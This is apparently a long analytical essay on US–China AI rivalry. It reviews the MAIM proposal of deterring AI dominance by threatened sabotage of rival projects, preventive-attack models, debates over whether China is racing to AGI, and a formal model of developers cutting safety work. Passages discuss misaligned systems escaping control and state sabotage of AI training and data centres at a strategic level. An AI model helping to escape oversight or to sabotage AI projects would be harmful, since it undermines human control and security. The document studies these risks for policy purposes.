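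China could become self-reliant without being ahead, and it is less clear whether Xi also wants to be ahead. *Red Kraken*, by Benjamin Jensen and Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says his major speech on AI in July 2026 cast Beijing as the leader of a new global AI order. It interprets the speech as a declaration that China intends to dominate the United States in the AI race. That goes further than its description of the speech supports, since a country can lead in setting international rules without having the best models. At the White House in September, Xi said the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to the Chinese account that Stan quoted, though a government that hoped to overtake its rival might say the same.

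### When both countries want to be ahead

If each country insists on a six-month lead over the other, at least one will not get it. Smaller demands can also conflict. If the United States wants to be at least six months ahead and China refuses to be more than three months behind, no gap satisfies both. Whatever one does to feel safer makes the other feel less safe, which scholars of international relations call a security dilemma. This dilemma is worst when the leader pauses for safety work, because that is the rival's best chance to catch up. Bauschard shares Katzke and Futerman's worry that China might act before an overwhelming American lead became permanent.

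Self-reliance alone would be easier to accommodate, since China could make all its own chips and still be a year behind. But Anthropic's plan depends on China being short of compute, and a self-reliant China would eventually have enough. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who say that containing China is the aim of both the Americans who want to slow down and those who don't.

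Amodei answers that a Chinese lead would be more dangerous than an American one. In the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would run alignment risks that American companies "are carefully preventing". He thinks that even if those projects avoided the risks, China could dominate democracies militarily. The claim about alignment is hard to reconcile with the same essay's account of the Hugging Face break-in, and with his admission that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic. The argument about military dominance is stronger, but it gives Chinese leaders no reason to accept an American lead.

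Another answer is that a secure American lead would eventually persuade China to make a deal. Lifland wants the United States to seek a deal sooner, by pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiating a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. Even this plan requires some lead, because the United States must be able to resume before China overtakes it.

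## The case for deterrence by threatened sabotage

A lead in AI large enough to make the United States feel safe might frighten China into attacking before the lead grew. In March 2025 three Americans published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which builds on that possibility. They were Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They argued that states would sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI, and that governments should organise this threat to deter such bids. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If it worked, it would slow both countries down without requiring trust between them or a secure lead for either.

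### From a bid for dominance to sabotage

Advocates of deterrence fear an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors with almost no human involvement. A six-month lead would then matter much more than it does while progress is steady. If one country's research ran ten times faster, it would do five years of work at the old pace in those six months. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, mention better missile defences, drones and cyberweapons as possible results. They worry less about any one weapon than about a rival that keeps inventing new ones faster than anyone else can respond. Other countries would also be in danger if the leading country lost control of its system, so they have reason to fear the project whether it succeeds or fails.

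The proposed response is a series of increasingly severe measures, starting with espionage to find out what a rival is building. A government may then secretly sabotage the training of a model, launch open cyberattacks on the project, or strike data centres and power supplies. The most severe measures are attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the rival a chance to back down before the next. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat is feasible because frontier projects need huge data centres that are hard to put underground, security at most AI companies is poor, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to interrupt.

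They also propose measures to keep sabotage from leading to war. Governments would tell each other which projects they might attack, keep talking as the technology changed, and eventually allow inspections of data centres. Developers would build those data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and would avoid fortifying them so heavily that a rival suspected a bid for dominance.

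The United States would therefore have to deliberately leave its most valuable AI projects partly exposed to China. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (2025), a review of the debate, Delaney concludes that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not want companies to reach the highest level of cybersecurity. But *Superintelligence Strategy* also calls for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. Companies would need defences that stop a terrorist group but still let in a Chinese intelligence agency, and these would be difficult to design.

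### MAIM compared with nuclear deterrence

The name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, the standoff in which a nuclear attack would bring devastating nuclear retaliation. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney, 2025) compares the two point by point, and the table draws mainly on that comparison.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack | A rival's progress towards AI dominance |
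| What the rival stands to lose | Its cities and armed forces | Its AI project, at least for a time |
| Can others see the trigger? | Usually, since they can detect launches | Often not, since progress is gradual and partly secret |
| Does the ability to respond survive a first strike? | Very probably | Unclear, since advanced AI might disable it |
| Would the response work? | Almost certainly | Unclear, since developers can rebuild data centres or move training |
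| Is it clear who attacked? | Yes | Perhaps not, especially after a cyberattack |

The most important difference between MAIM and nuclear deterrence is the trigger. A nuclear power can wait until it is attacked, because it will still be able to retaliate. Under MAIM, a government has to act first, while its rival is still building advanced AI. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, that this reverses the logic of the Cold War. In his view, peace depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the official policy.

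Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two systems differ but say critics are applying the wrong test. They argue that a saboteur doesn't need a force that can survive a first strike, because it doesn't wait to be attacked. It doesn't need to be identified either, because a government that expects its project to fail has less reason to start, whoever causes the failure. They compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. They want MAIM to hold only for some years, until states can move to a safer arrangement.

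The reply about attribution works for a single act of sabotage, but not for the escalation ladder. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that a rival can learn from early, limited attacks that it has crossed a line. It can't learn this from an anonymous failure, which its engineers may put down to a bug. The comparison with Iran is also weak, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

### When would a preventive attack make sense?

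A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. In the simplest model, a government launches one when

*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is its estimate of the chance that the rival will permanently dominate it, *L* is how bad that would be, and *C* is the expected cost of attacking.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a government counts domination by its rival as a loss of 100. An attack brings a guaranteed loss of 5 and a 5% chance of nuclear war, which is a loss of 300. The expected loss from attacking is 5 + 0.05 × 300 = 20, so the government attacks if it thinks the chance of domination is above 20%.

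This assumes that the attack removes the danger entirely. If it removes only half, the government gains half as much and needs to be 40% sure that it would otherwise be dominated. If the chance of nuclear war is also 20% instead of 5%, the expected loss rises to 65, and the attack is not worthwhile even for a government that is certain it would be dominated.

Sabotage may well be only partly effective. *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. Its author, David Abecassis, had also seen players in tabletop exercises sabotage each other's AI projects many times, which slowed the projects but never stopped them.

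Uncertainty about the rival's progress affects *p* most directly. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence. They could also miss a real rush, because satellite photographs can't show a new algorithm. The strength of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, surprised senior American officials in January 2025.

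Errors like these can cause an attack even if they average out to zero. Suppose the true chance of domination is 15%, and analysts' estimates are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 30%. If the government attacks whenever the estimate is above 20%, it will attack by mistake one time in three. If the true chance is 30% and estimates range from 10% to 50%, it will wrongly hold back one time in four. Better intelligence reduces both errors, so each country has some interest in letting the other see what it is doing.

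Leaders also have to guess *L*, the loss. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a country destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons or block its retaliation. His reasons are that nobody could test such an operation in advance, and that the defender could use decoys and keep its systems off networks. If he is right, leaders have much less reason to attack. But Karl Mueller points out in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe, so they may attack if they think a disarming strike is coming, even though such a strike is technically impossible.

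The expected harm to the saboteur depends on how the victim would respond, which is hard to predict when the victim's AI may be more advanced than it looks. Cyberattacks seem like the low-risk option, but so far they have rarely had strategic effects, partly because sophisticated attacks need so many experts. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, expects AI agents to relieve that shortage. The agents would make both sabotage and the victim's retaliation more effective. Wildeford and Delaney add that American nuclear policy under the first Trump administration left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

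The model leaves out the option of waiting for better information, which is most attractive when a government knows little. MIRI thinks deep uncertainty could make leaders more cautious or lead them to assume the worst. A government has less reason to wait if it expects a breakthrough within days or fears that its rival is about to attack first.

### RAND's study of preventive attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Burdette and Demelash asked whether AGI could lead states to war. They set out the variables that push leaders towards a preventive attack and considered how these would apply to AGI. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examines three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low. It finds an attack relatively more likely when a state wants to preserve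 its existing AGI monopoly than when it wants to prevent a rival from gaining one.

This finding fits poorly with MAIM, which relies mainly on the country that is behind to make the threat. One possible reason for it, based on the simple model, is that a country with AGI knows from experience what a rival would gain by building it, and may expect its own AI to limit its losses if it attacks. The country that is behind would have to guess how much its rival stands to gain, and would be attacking a stronger opponent.

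If so, the United States might be the more likely attacker, as long as it stays ahead. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), urges the US government to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, even though CNAS doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance.

The newsletter Import AI concluded from the RAND study that war becomes more likely if leaders believe in powerful AI. Experts who explain the technology to governments may therefore be making them more afraid of other countries' projects as well as more careful about their own.

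RAND's conclusion about war doesn't rule out sabotage short of war. Delaney estimates the chance that MAIM will actually restrain the United States by splitting it into three steps:

- China comes to expect that a lone American superintelligence would leave it almost powerless (70%).
- China then takes action that delays American AI by at least six months (60%).
- The United States backs down (60%).

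Multiplying these gives about 25%. The same figures give a 17% chance that China takes such action and the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). So for every three futures in which MAIM restrains the United States, there are about two in which sabotage begins and the United States carries on. These are one researcher's estimates, but a supporter of MAIM needs a reason to think the ratio is much better.

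### Objections and the authors' replies

Nuclear deterrence has an obvious red line, an act that everyone knows will bring a response. Hendrycks has proposed fully automated AI research as the red line for AI. MIRI thinks this comes too late, because recursive self-improvement might outpace any response. It also thinks there would be no clear moment to act, because AI's share of the research grows gradually. According to Amodei, this gradual process is already under way.

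Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion would probably take months or years, and that vague threats can deter. Nobody knows how bad a cyberattack on American infrastructure would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the power grid. But everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas a laboratory can automate its research without anyone outside noticing. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating compute in data centres. Outsiders could monitor these more easily, though such a line would also delay useful AI.

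Critics also doubt that a saboteur could destroy enough AI sites. Mazarr says neither country could hit hundreds of them in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that protecting such sites would take time and money that a racing country would rather spend on AI. That may be true for now, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, so states will attack such targets in wartime, but attacking them on the soil of a nuclear power is a much bigger step.

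*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), raises the most damaging objection. A country loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it might as well try. If success is worth 100 and the attempt uses resources worth 10, trying is worthwhile unless sabotage works more than 90% of the time. To change this, the threat has to include some further punishment, which brings the two countries closer to war.

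Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a country determined to race. Such a country might choose a less alarming method than a recursion, and it would have to spend heavily on protection. If it also refused all talks, others would at least know its intentions. This is a much weaker claim than saying that nobody will dare to make a bid.

As for escalation, Mazarr and his colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other obsessively and misreads what it sees. Hendrycks and Khoja say the race to superintelligence creates this danger with or without MAIM, and that agreed warnings and inspections would reduce it. They are probably right that governments would consider sabotage anyway. But a government that adopts MAIM also prepares its attacks in advance and leaves its own projects open to sabotage, and it takes on those risks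 even if inspections never begin.

Mazarr proposes instead that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI, while improving their intelligence-gathering, keeping up in AI and making their societies harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, similarly puts resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it. Mazarr's plan depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment looks like the last chance to act. If he is right, the United States should disperse and protect its data centres. MAIM calls for almost the opposite, so the government can't put off the choice until it knows how fast AI will develop.

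### Does deterrence need good relations?

MAIM could begin between enemies, because intelligence agencies already spy on foreign AI projects and need no treaty to prepare cyberattacks. But governments would need to be in contact to make the threat less dangerous, whether by agreeing on what counts as a recursion, explaining a suspicious data centre or arranging inspections. MIRI points out that the plan is circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat. Regular talks could solve this problem. Threats against targets unrelated to AI could also solve it, but with a much higher risk of war.

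Deterrence might therefore make trust unnecessary, but the two governments would still need to communicate. The incident channel they agreed to in September 2026 might help with urgent questions, though they set it up for accidents, not for disclosing their most advanced projects.

Friendlier relations would also make an attack less attractive, because leaders who expect a rival to leave them alone have less to lose if it wins the AI race. Promises may not be enough, since nothing would force the winner to keep them. Delaney suggests that the United States could write into the specifications of its AI models that they must not help overthrow foreign governments, though he doubts it would restrict itself that much. Even if relations were close, each country would have reason to fear the other's project, since either might lose control of its AI.

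Governments could test some of this now. They could give analysts only the information a foreign spy might obtain about a domestic laboratory, and ask them when its research became heavily automated. The laboratory's own records would show how late or wrong the analysts were. A second team could simulate sabotage and measure how long the laboratory took to recover. The case for MAIM would look much stronger if analysts noticed the automation within weeks and the laboratory took many months to recover.

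Chinese leaders' beliefs are harder to test. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual contest and do not expect a moment when China falls decisively behind. If their leaders agree, they have little reason to threaten American data centres, and MAIM will not restrain the United States.

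## The case that US–China relations matter less than claimed

Proposals to calm relations, stay ahead or threaten sabotage all assume that the rivalry between the two governments strongly affects how dangerous AI development becomes. Some researchers doubt this. They argue that American companies are mostly racing each other, that China is not trying to win the race Americans think they are in, or that official talks change little. Any one of these claims could be true without the others, and each would weaken the argument for a different pathway to catastrophe.

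### Competition between American companies

*China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, a 2025 article by Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke in The Wire China, argued that the race to AGI is real but is between American companies. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology, said these companies' wish to reach AGI before one another was driving their spending on data centres, which estimates put at a trillion dollars or more across the United States in 2027. If this is right, friendlier relations with China would do little to slow them down.

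The companies often give a different account in Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, from May 2026, collects cases in which they cited China while asking for money or lighter regulation. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and his company needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later decided this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests before release would "let China take the lead on AI".

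These cases show that the China argument is useful to companies, but a company can exaggerate a threat it believes in. The article also draws on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it is not independent support for his view.

Supporters of better relations can reply that the government could restrain all American companies at once, and that rivalry with China discourages it from doing so. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that talk of an arms race has led the United States to sacrifice regulation at home. For example, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), Trump said on 26 September 2026 that people who wanted to put brakes on AI were trying to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot".

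Even if China is friendly, a company that delays alone can lose first place to an American competitor. If a law made every American company wait, their lead over China would limit how long they could delay, and relations with China would then start to matter.

It is less clear that warmer relations would make such a law more likely. Trump made his remark about brakes the day after Xi's state visit ended, so a friendly summit had not made him drop the argument. *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported that three days later, the White House secured a voluntary safety agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. American companies can therefore agree on at least some common limits without waiting for China, though a voluntary agreement may not last if one of them falls behind.

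Others think the domestic and international races are both real. A Hoover Institution working paper (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one among about five companies and the other between the two superpowers. In *Why Washington fears China's open source AI*, Chan calls the contest between the countries "arguably a bigger AI race" than the one between OpenAI and Anthropic, though he means a contest for global influence, not specifically for AGI.

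Even if domestic competition, such as that between OpenAI and Anthropic, explained all of the haste in AI development, this would weaken only the argument that US–China rivalry causes racing. Relations between the two countries could still affect whether an officer near Taiwan mistakes a false alarm for an attack, whether either government bombs the other's data centres or uses AI against it, and whether they share warnings about misaligned systems.

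In the example with invented figures from the start of the discussion, calm relations cut the total risk by 3.3 percentage points, partly by lowering the chance that a misaligned system escapes. If calm relations had no effect on that chance, the benefit would fall to 1.4 points, all of it from lower risks of war and misuse.

### Is China racing to AGI?

Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, has also questioned whether China is in the race. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argued that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. He wrote that the story of a US–China race for global dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). He and Loke found that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon, and that its top leaders had not made AGI a national priority.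 If they are right, the United States could slow down without a Chinese promise to do the same, because China is not racing to build AGI.

Much of the evidence comes from the Chinese government's plans and spending. Its main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative of August 2025, aims to spread AI through industry and public services, and Transformer notes that it mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. Transformer also points out that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise compute, which a serious state project to build AGI would need. Chan (2026) testified to Congress that achieving AGI was not the goal of Chinese policymakers. He describes them elsewhere as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning they are convinced AI will transform the economy but are not preoccupied with matching human intelligence.

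Other analysts read the same policies differently. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, an article for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, Johnson (2025) argued that Beijing is pursuing AGI and the wide industrial use of AI together. He pointed to a state-backed AGI institute founded in Beijing in 2020, a 2023 city plan for "exploring new paths toward AGI", and provincial competitions and subsidies. These show that parts of the Chinese state have supported AGI research for years. His reading of the national plans is less convincing, because he often counts general support for large models as support for AGI.

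Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) also holds that China is pursuing AGI in several ways alongside practical uses of AI. One is "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world through robots and other machines. On this view, putting AI into factories could itself be AGI research, so a plan for industrial use does not show that China lacks interest in AGI.

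China's five-year plan, released in March 2026, calls for exploring ways to develop AGI. The Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", so earlier uses were ambiguous. But Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, points out that the plan lists AGI separately from general-purpose large models, so that translation no longer fits well. She still calls Beijing "AGI-curious", because AGI does not appear in the plan's executive summary and the government's nearer-term targets concern deployment.

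Chinese companies have moved further than their government. In February the developer MiniMax said that AI was writing 80% of its new code. In June *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese developers were trying to catch up with American companies in self-improving AI. By November, according to jacquesthibs, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. A 2026 article in The Wire China also argued that strong models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 are evidence that Chinese laboratories care about more than cheap applications.

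The evidence about Xi is more ambiguous. He attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, which *Xi Jinping warns against creating 'new historical injustices' in AI era* (Ma 2026) took as a sign that AI was becoming a pillar of China's geopolitical strategy. The November essay in *Qiushi* showed that this authoritative Party journal now takes an intelligence explosion seriously, but as a danger. Yet just before Xi's September visit to Washington, *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei 2026) still described Chinese officials as focused on state control and widespread domestic use. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) concluded in October that only Washington seemed to be promoting the story of a race to superintelligence.

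This suggests that the sceptics are still mostly right about the Chinese government, but their conclusion is less reassuring than it was in 2025. A laboratory can automate its own research whatever the national plan calls that work. Qian notes that Chinese companies build coding agents because the agents are useful, and seldom describe the work in the terms Western analysts look for. An American analyst who relied on official documents could therefore miss the most important developments.

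Beijing's restraint may also reflect a shortage of chips. At the Shanghai conference, Chinese engineers described Huawei's AI chips as roughly two generations behind the leading ones, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. A government with too little compute for an American-style push has good reason to prefer other goals, and it might change its mind if it had more compute. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) found that Chinese AI policy had shifted in cycles as leaders revised their view of the country's technological and economic strength.

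A race can also begin by mistake. If American leaders wrongly believe that China is sprinting towards AGI, they may speed up, and Chinese leaders may speed up in response. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself warns that the story of a race could become self-fulfilling. Transformer reported that a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai said the American AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. If the race rests on a misunderstanding, good communication between the governments becomes more valuable, because it could correct the mistake.

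If China is not racing, the racing pathway and one motive for war are both much weaker. Leaders who see AI as something like electricity are less likely to attack a rival's data centres for fear of permanent domination. But they may still put AI into weapons and surveillance systems, so the other routes to escalation and misuse would remain. The US and China would also still need to coordinate on misalignment, because a powerful Chinese model could escape control even if its makers had only wanted to sell software.

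### Do official talks achieve anything?

Critics of official dialogue point mainly to the Geneva meeting of May 2024. Geopolitechs explains that the two governments sent delegations with different purposes. The Americans treated the meeting as specialised talks on AI safety, misuse and national security. The Chinese treated it as part of a wider effort to steady relations, and gave the ministries that handle AI only supporting roles. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese objected to restrictions on chips. The meeting produced no joint statement, cooperation project or set of rules.

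In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a report for the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, Camp and Bachman (2025) called the results of the talks modest. They thought the most significant advance was the statement Biden and Xi made that November on human control of nuclear weapons. By April 2025 the Trump administration had not said whether it would continue the dialogue.

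Asia Society blames the end of the Geneva channel on a gap between expertise and authority, which persists in both governments. It says that approval from leaders without the right institutions produces "a channel, not a process". The US government's largest group of specialists in testing frontier models works at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which cannot stop a company from releasing a model. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new director four days after he started, because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the centre to pause publishing its test results. China has no agency clearly in charge of evaluating the risks of frontier models. Even if both presidents wanted an agreement, they would struggle to send negotiators who understood the models and had the authority to make commitments.

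Trump's attitude may also limit what the new dialogue can do. The day after Xi's September visit ended, Trump said that he "would rather not integrate" American and Chinese work on AI, because a leading country does not open up to its rival.

All of this counts against the talks held so far, but one meeting is weak evidence of what regular talks could achieve. Geopolitechs saw Geneva as a chance to start a dialogue, and thought it meaningful that the two governments could discuss the subject calmly. Camp and Bachman responded to the modest results by recommending a separate dialogue on military AI and more technical experts in unofficial talks. Asia Society finds conditions somewhat better in 2026, with more technical expertise available for the talks. Bessent, who plays a leading part in the American effort, also has the president's confidence. But his staff is small, and a dialogue that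 relies on one official's standing could end when he leaves office.

If talks are mostly symbolic, coordination is harder to achieve, because sharing test results and warnings requires officials who meet and can act on what they learn. The case for emergency channels, which are meant to prevent escalation, would weaken too. But relations could still affect the risk even if dialogue did not improve them. For example, a war over Taiwan would make AI more dangerous whether or not earlier talks had been useful.

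### Observations that would settle these disputes

Researchers could help test the argument from domestic competition by recording how long American companies spend testing their models, and whether they cut that time after a strong Chinese release or only after a strong American one. The sceptics would have a strong case if companies cut testing time only after American releases and did not lengthen it during a year of good relations. The sceptics would look wrong if companies kept their September 2026 safety agreement until a Chinese model caught up, and then abandoned it. Internal messages about why managers brought a release forward would be better evidence than the managers' speeches in Washington.

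For China, the most useful sign to watch is how the government allocates chips. Moving compute from ordinary industry to one or two laboratories would suggest that Beijing had started to race towards AGI, as would setting an official target date for it. If China obtained many more advanced chips and still spread them across factories, hospitals and government offices, the sceptics would be right about its priorities, because scarcity could no longer explain the choice. Limits on exporting China's best models, which Beijing was reportedly considering in 2026, would be harder to interpret, because a government might impose them either to win a race to AGI or to protect a valuable industry.

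The official dialogue will be tested when the two governments quarrel or the people in charge change. If technical agencies met between formal rounds, or if one government's warning during a real incident changed what the other did, that would suggest the dialogue had become more than a summit announcement. If either side cancels the talks over chips or Taiwan, or the next American president lets them lapse as Trump did in 2025, critics will have a second example, after Geneva, of talks that did not last.

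## Does rivalry make developers cut safety work?

A developer that fears losing a race has a motive to skimp on safety, but how much it skimps depends on how much it would gain. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this choice. Several teams, which could be companies or countries, compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each can move faster by taking fewer precautions, and a badly made AI would be a disaster for all of them.

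### The race model

There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* + (1 − *s*) wins, so greater capability and fewer precautions both improve a team's chances. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Only the winner runs its AI, so the losers' precautions make no difference.

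A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. Here *e* stands for enmity, or how much worse the team considers a rival's safe win than its own. At 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows any team's capability, even its own, all teams are in the same position and choose the same safety level, *s*. We can find *s* by considering what happens when one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

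- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. A safe win of its own is worth *e* more than a rival's, and the AI is safe with probability *s*, so the expected gain is ε × *se*/μ.
- It had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The expected loss is ε/*n*.

Teams keep cutting safety while the gain is larger than the loss. They stop when the two are equal, which gives

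*s* = μ/(*ne*)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams and μ = 1, an enmity of 1 gives *s* = 0.5 and a 50% chance of disaster. At 0.8 the chance is 37.5%, and at 0.5 or below it is zero.

Relations between countries enter the model through enmity. If two governments are on good terms, each can expect the other to share some of the benefits of winning and not to use its AI to dominate the loser. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

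High enmity values are more extreme than they look. A team with an enmity of 0.8 would accept a gamble with up to an 80% chance of disaster, and its own safe win otherwise, over a certain safe win for its rival. Few officials would say they would take that gamble if disaster meant human extinction. They might if they had a smaller disaster in mind, or if they thought a Chinese superintelligence would be as bad as losing control of their own, as in one of Katzke and Futerman's examples.

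Diplomacy can change only part of enmity, which is how much a state dreads losing to its rival. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) point out that this dread may come from distrust of the rival or from the prospect that the technology would make any winner much stronger. They presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. But if leaders come to believe that AI will give the winner total dominance, enmity could rise even between countries that get on fairly well.

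With five teams, an enmity of 1 gives an 80% chance of disaster, and the risk disappears only if enmity is 0.2 or lower, so competition between firms could keep the race dangerous even if the two governments became friendly. A higher μ makes skill matter more relative to haste. If μ is 2, two teams that know nothing about capabilities take full precautions even at maximum enmity.

### What happens when teams know their positions

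Developers usually know something about how capable they are. If each of two teams knows only its own capability, the equilibrium safety level is *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the biggest risks because they are unlikely to win any other way.

If everyone knows every capability, the leader only has to worry about the team just behind it. That team can overtake by setting its safety lower than the leader's by slightly more than the leader's head start. Winning this way is worth about *s* − lead, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety at which overtaking isn't worthwhile:

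*s* = lead/*e*

again up to a maximum of 1. The table applies the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice* to two teams with μ = 1.

| Enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 37.5% | 63% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The risk is lowest when neither team knows either team's capability, because a team then can't tell whether cutting corners would help. Better relations also reduce the risk less when teams know more. Halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 removes all the risk when neither capability is known, but only about three-eighths of it when both are public. Whether public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge depends on the other parameters. If μ is 2 and enmity is 1, the chance of disaster is 33% when capabilities are private and 42% when they are public.

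The formula for the leader's safety combines the argument that a lead gives a developer time with the usually competing argument that calmer relations reduce haste. If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 1, the leader's safety is 0.2. Doubling the lead or halving enmity raises it to 0.4. A policy that doubled both the lead and enmity would leave safety at 0.2.

This complicates the case for more openness between the two governments. If they exchange test results and discover that their best models are nearly equal, each has more reason to hurry. But the danger comes from learning about a rival's capabilities, not its precautions. If each country could check that the other was still taking agreed precautions, it could promise to match them, and Emery-Xu and colleagues note that information can help when states can make such agreements. An inspector who confirms that a company has finished its safety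 tests reveals less about how close the race is than one who publishes the model's scores.

### When luck also decides the race

Armstrong and his colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this by adding luck to a race between two states. In their version,

chance of winning = 1/(1 + exp(−*m* × lead in score))

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race, or how much a small advantage matters. Suppose two states are level and one gives up a tenth of full safety. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 52% if *m* is 1, to 65% if *m* is 6, and to 99% if *m* is 50. The original model is the extreme case in which *m* is infinite.

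Luck can reverse the result about openness. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities was safer than private knowledge when *m* was below about 6, and more dangerous when it was above. Public knowledge makes states compete less if they learn they are far apart, but cut more corners if they learn they are close. When luck matters a lot, close rivals have less reason to cut corners, because a little extra haste no longer decides the race. Secrecy is then the bigger problem, since a weak state that doesn't know its rival's strength may still gamble. In either version, the risk is never higher when states know nobody's capabilities, including their own, than under private knowledge, but no government can choose to be ignorant of its own capabilities.

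So the value of openness depends on how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development and high when each new version improves on a known design. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists on several sides still published important results. By 1942 the United States could forecast how long the work would take, and it spent far more on building a bomb first. Frontier AI now looks more like the later stage, because companies mostly build on known methods. If so, publishing exactly how close the two countries are in the race could be harmful. Leaders may also overestimate decisiveness, and the model implies they would then cut safety for very little advantage.

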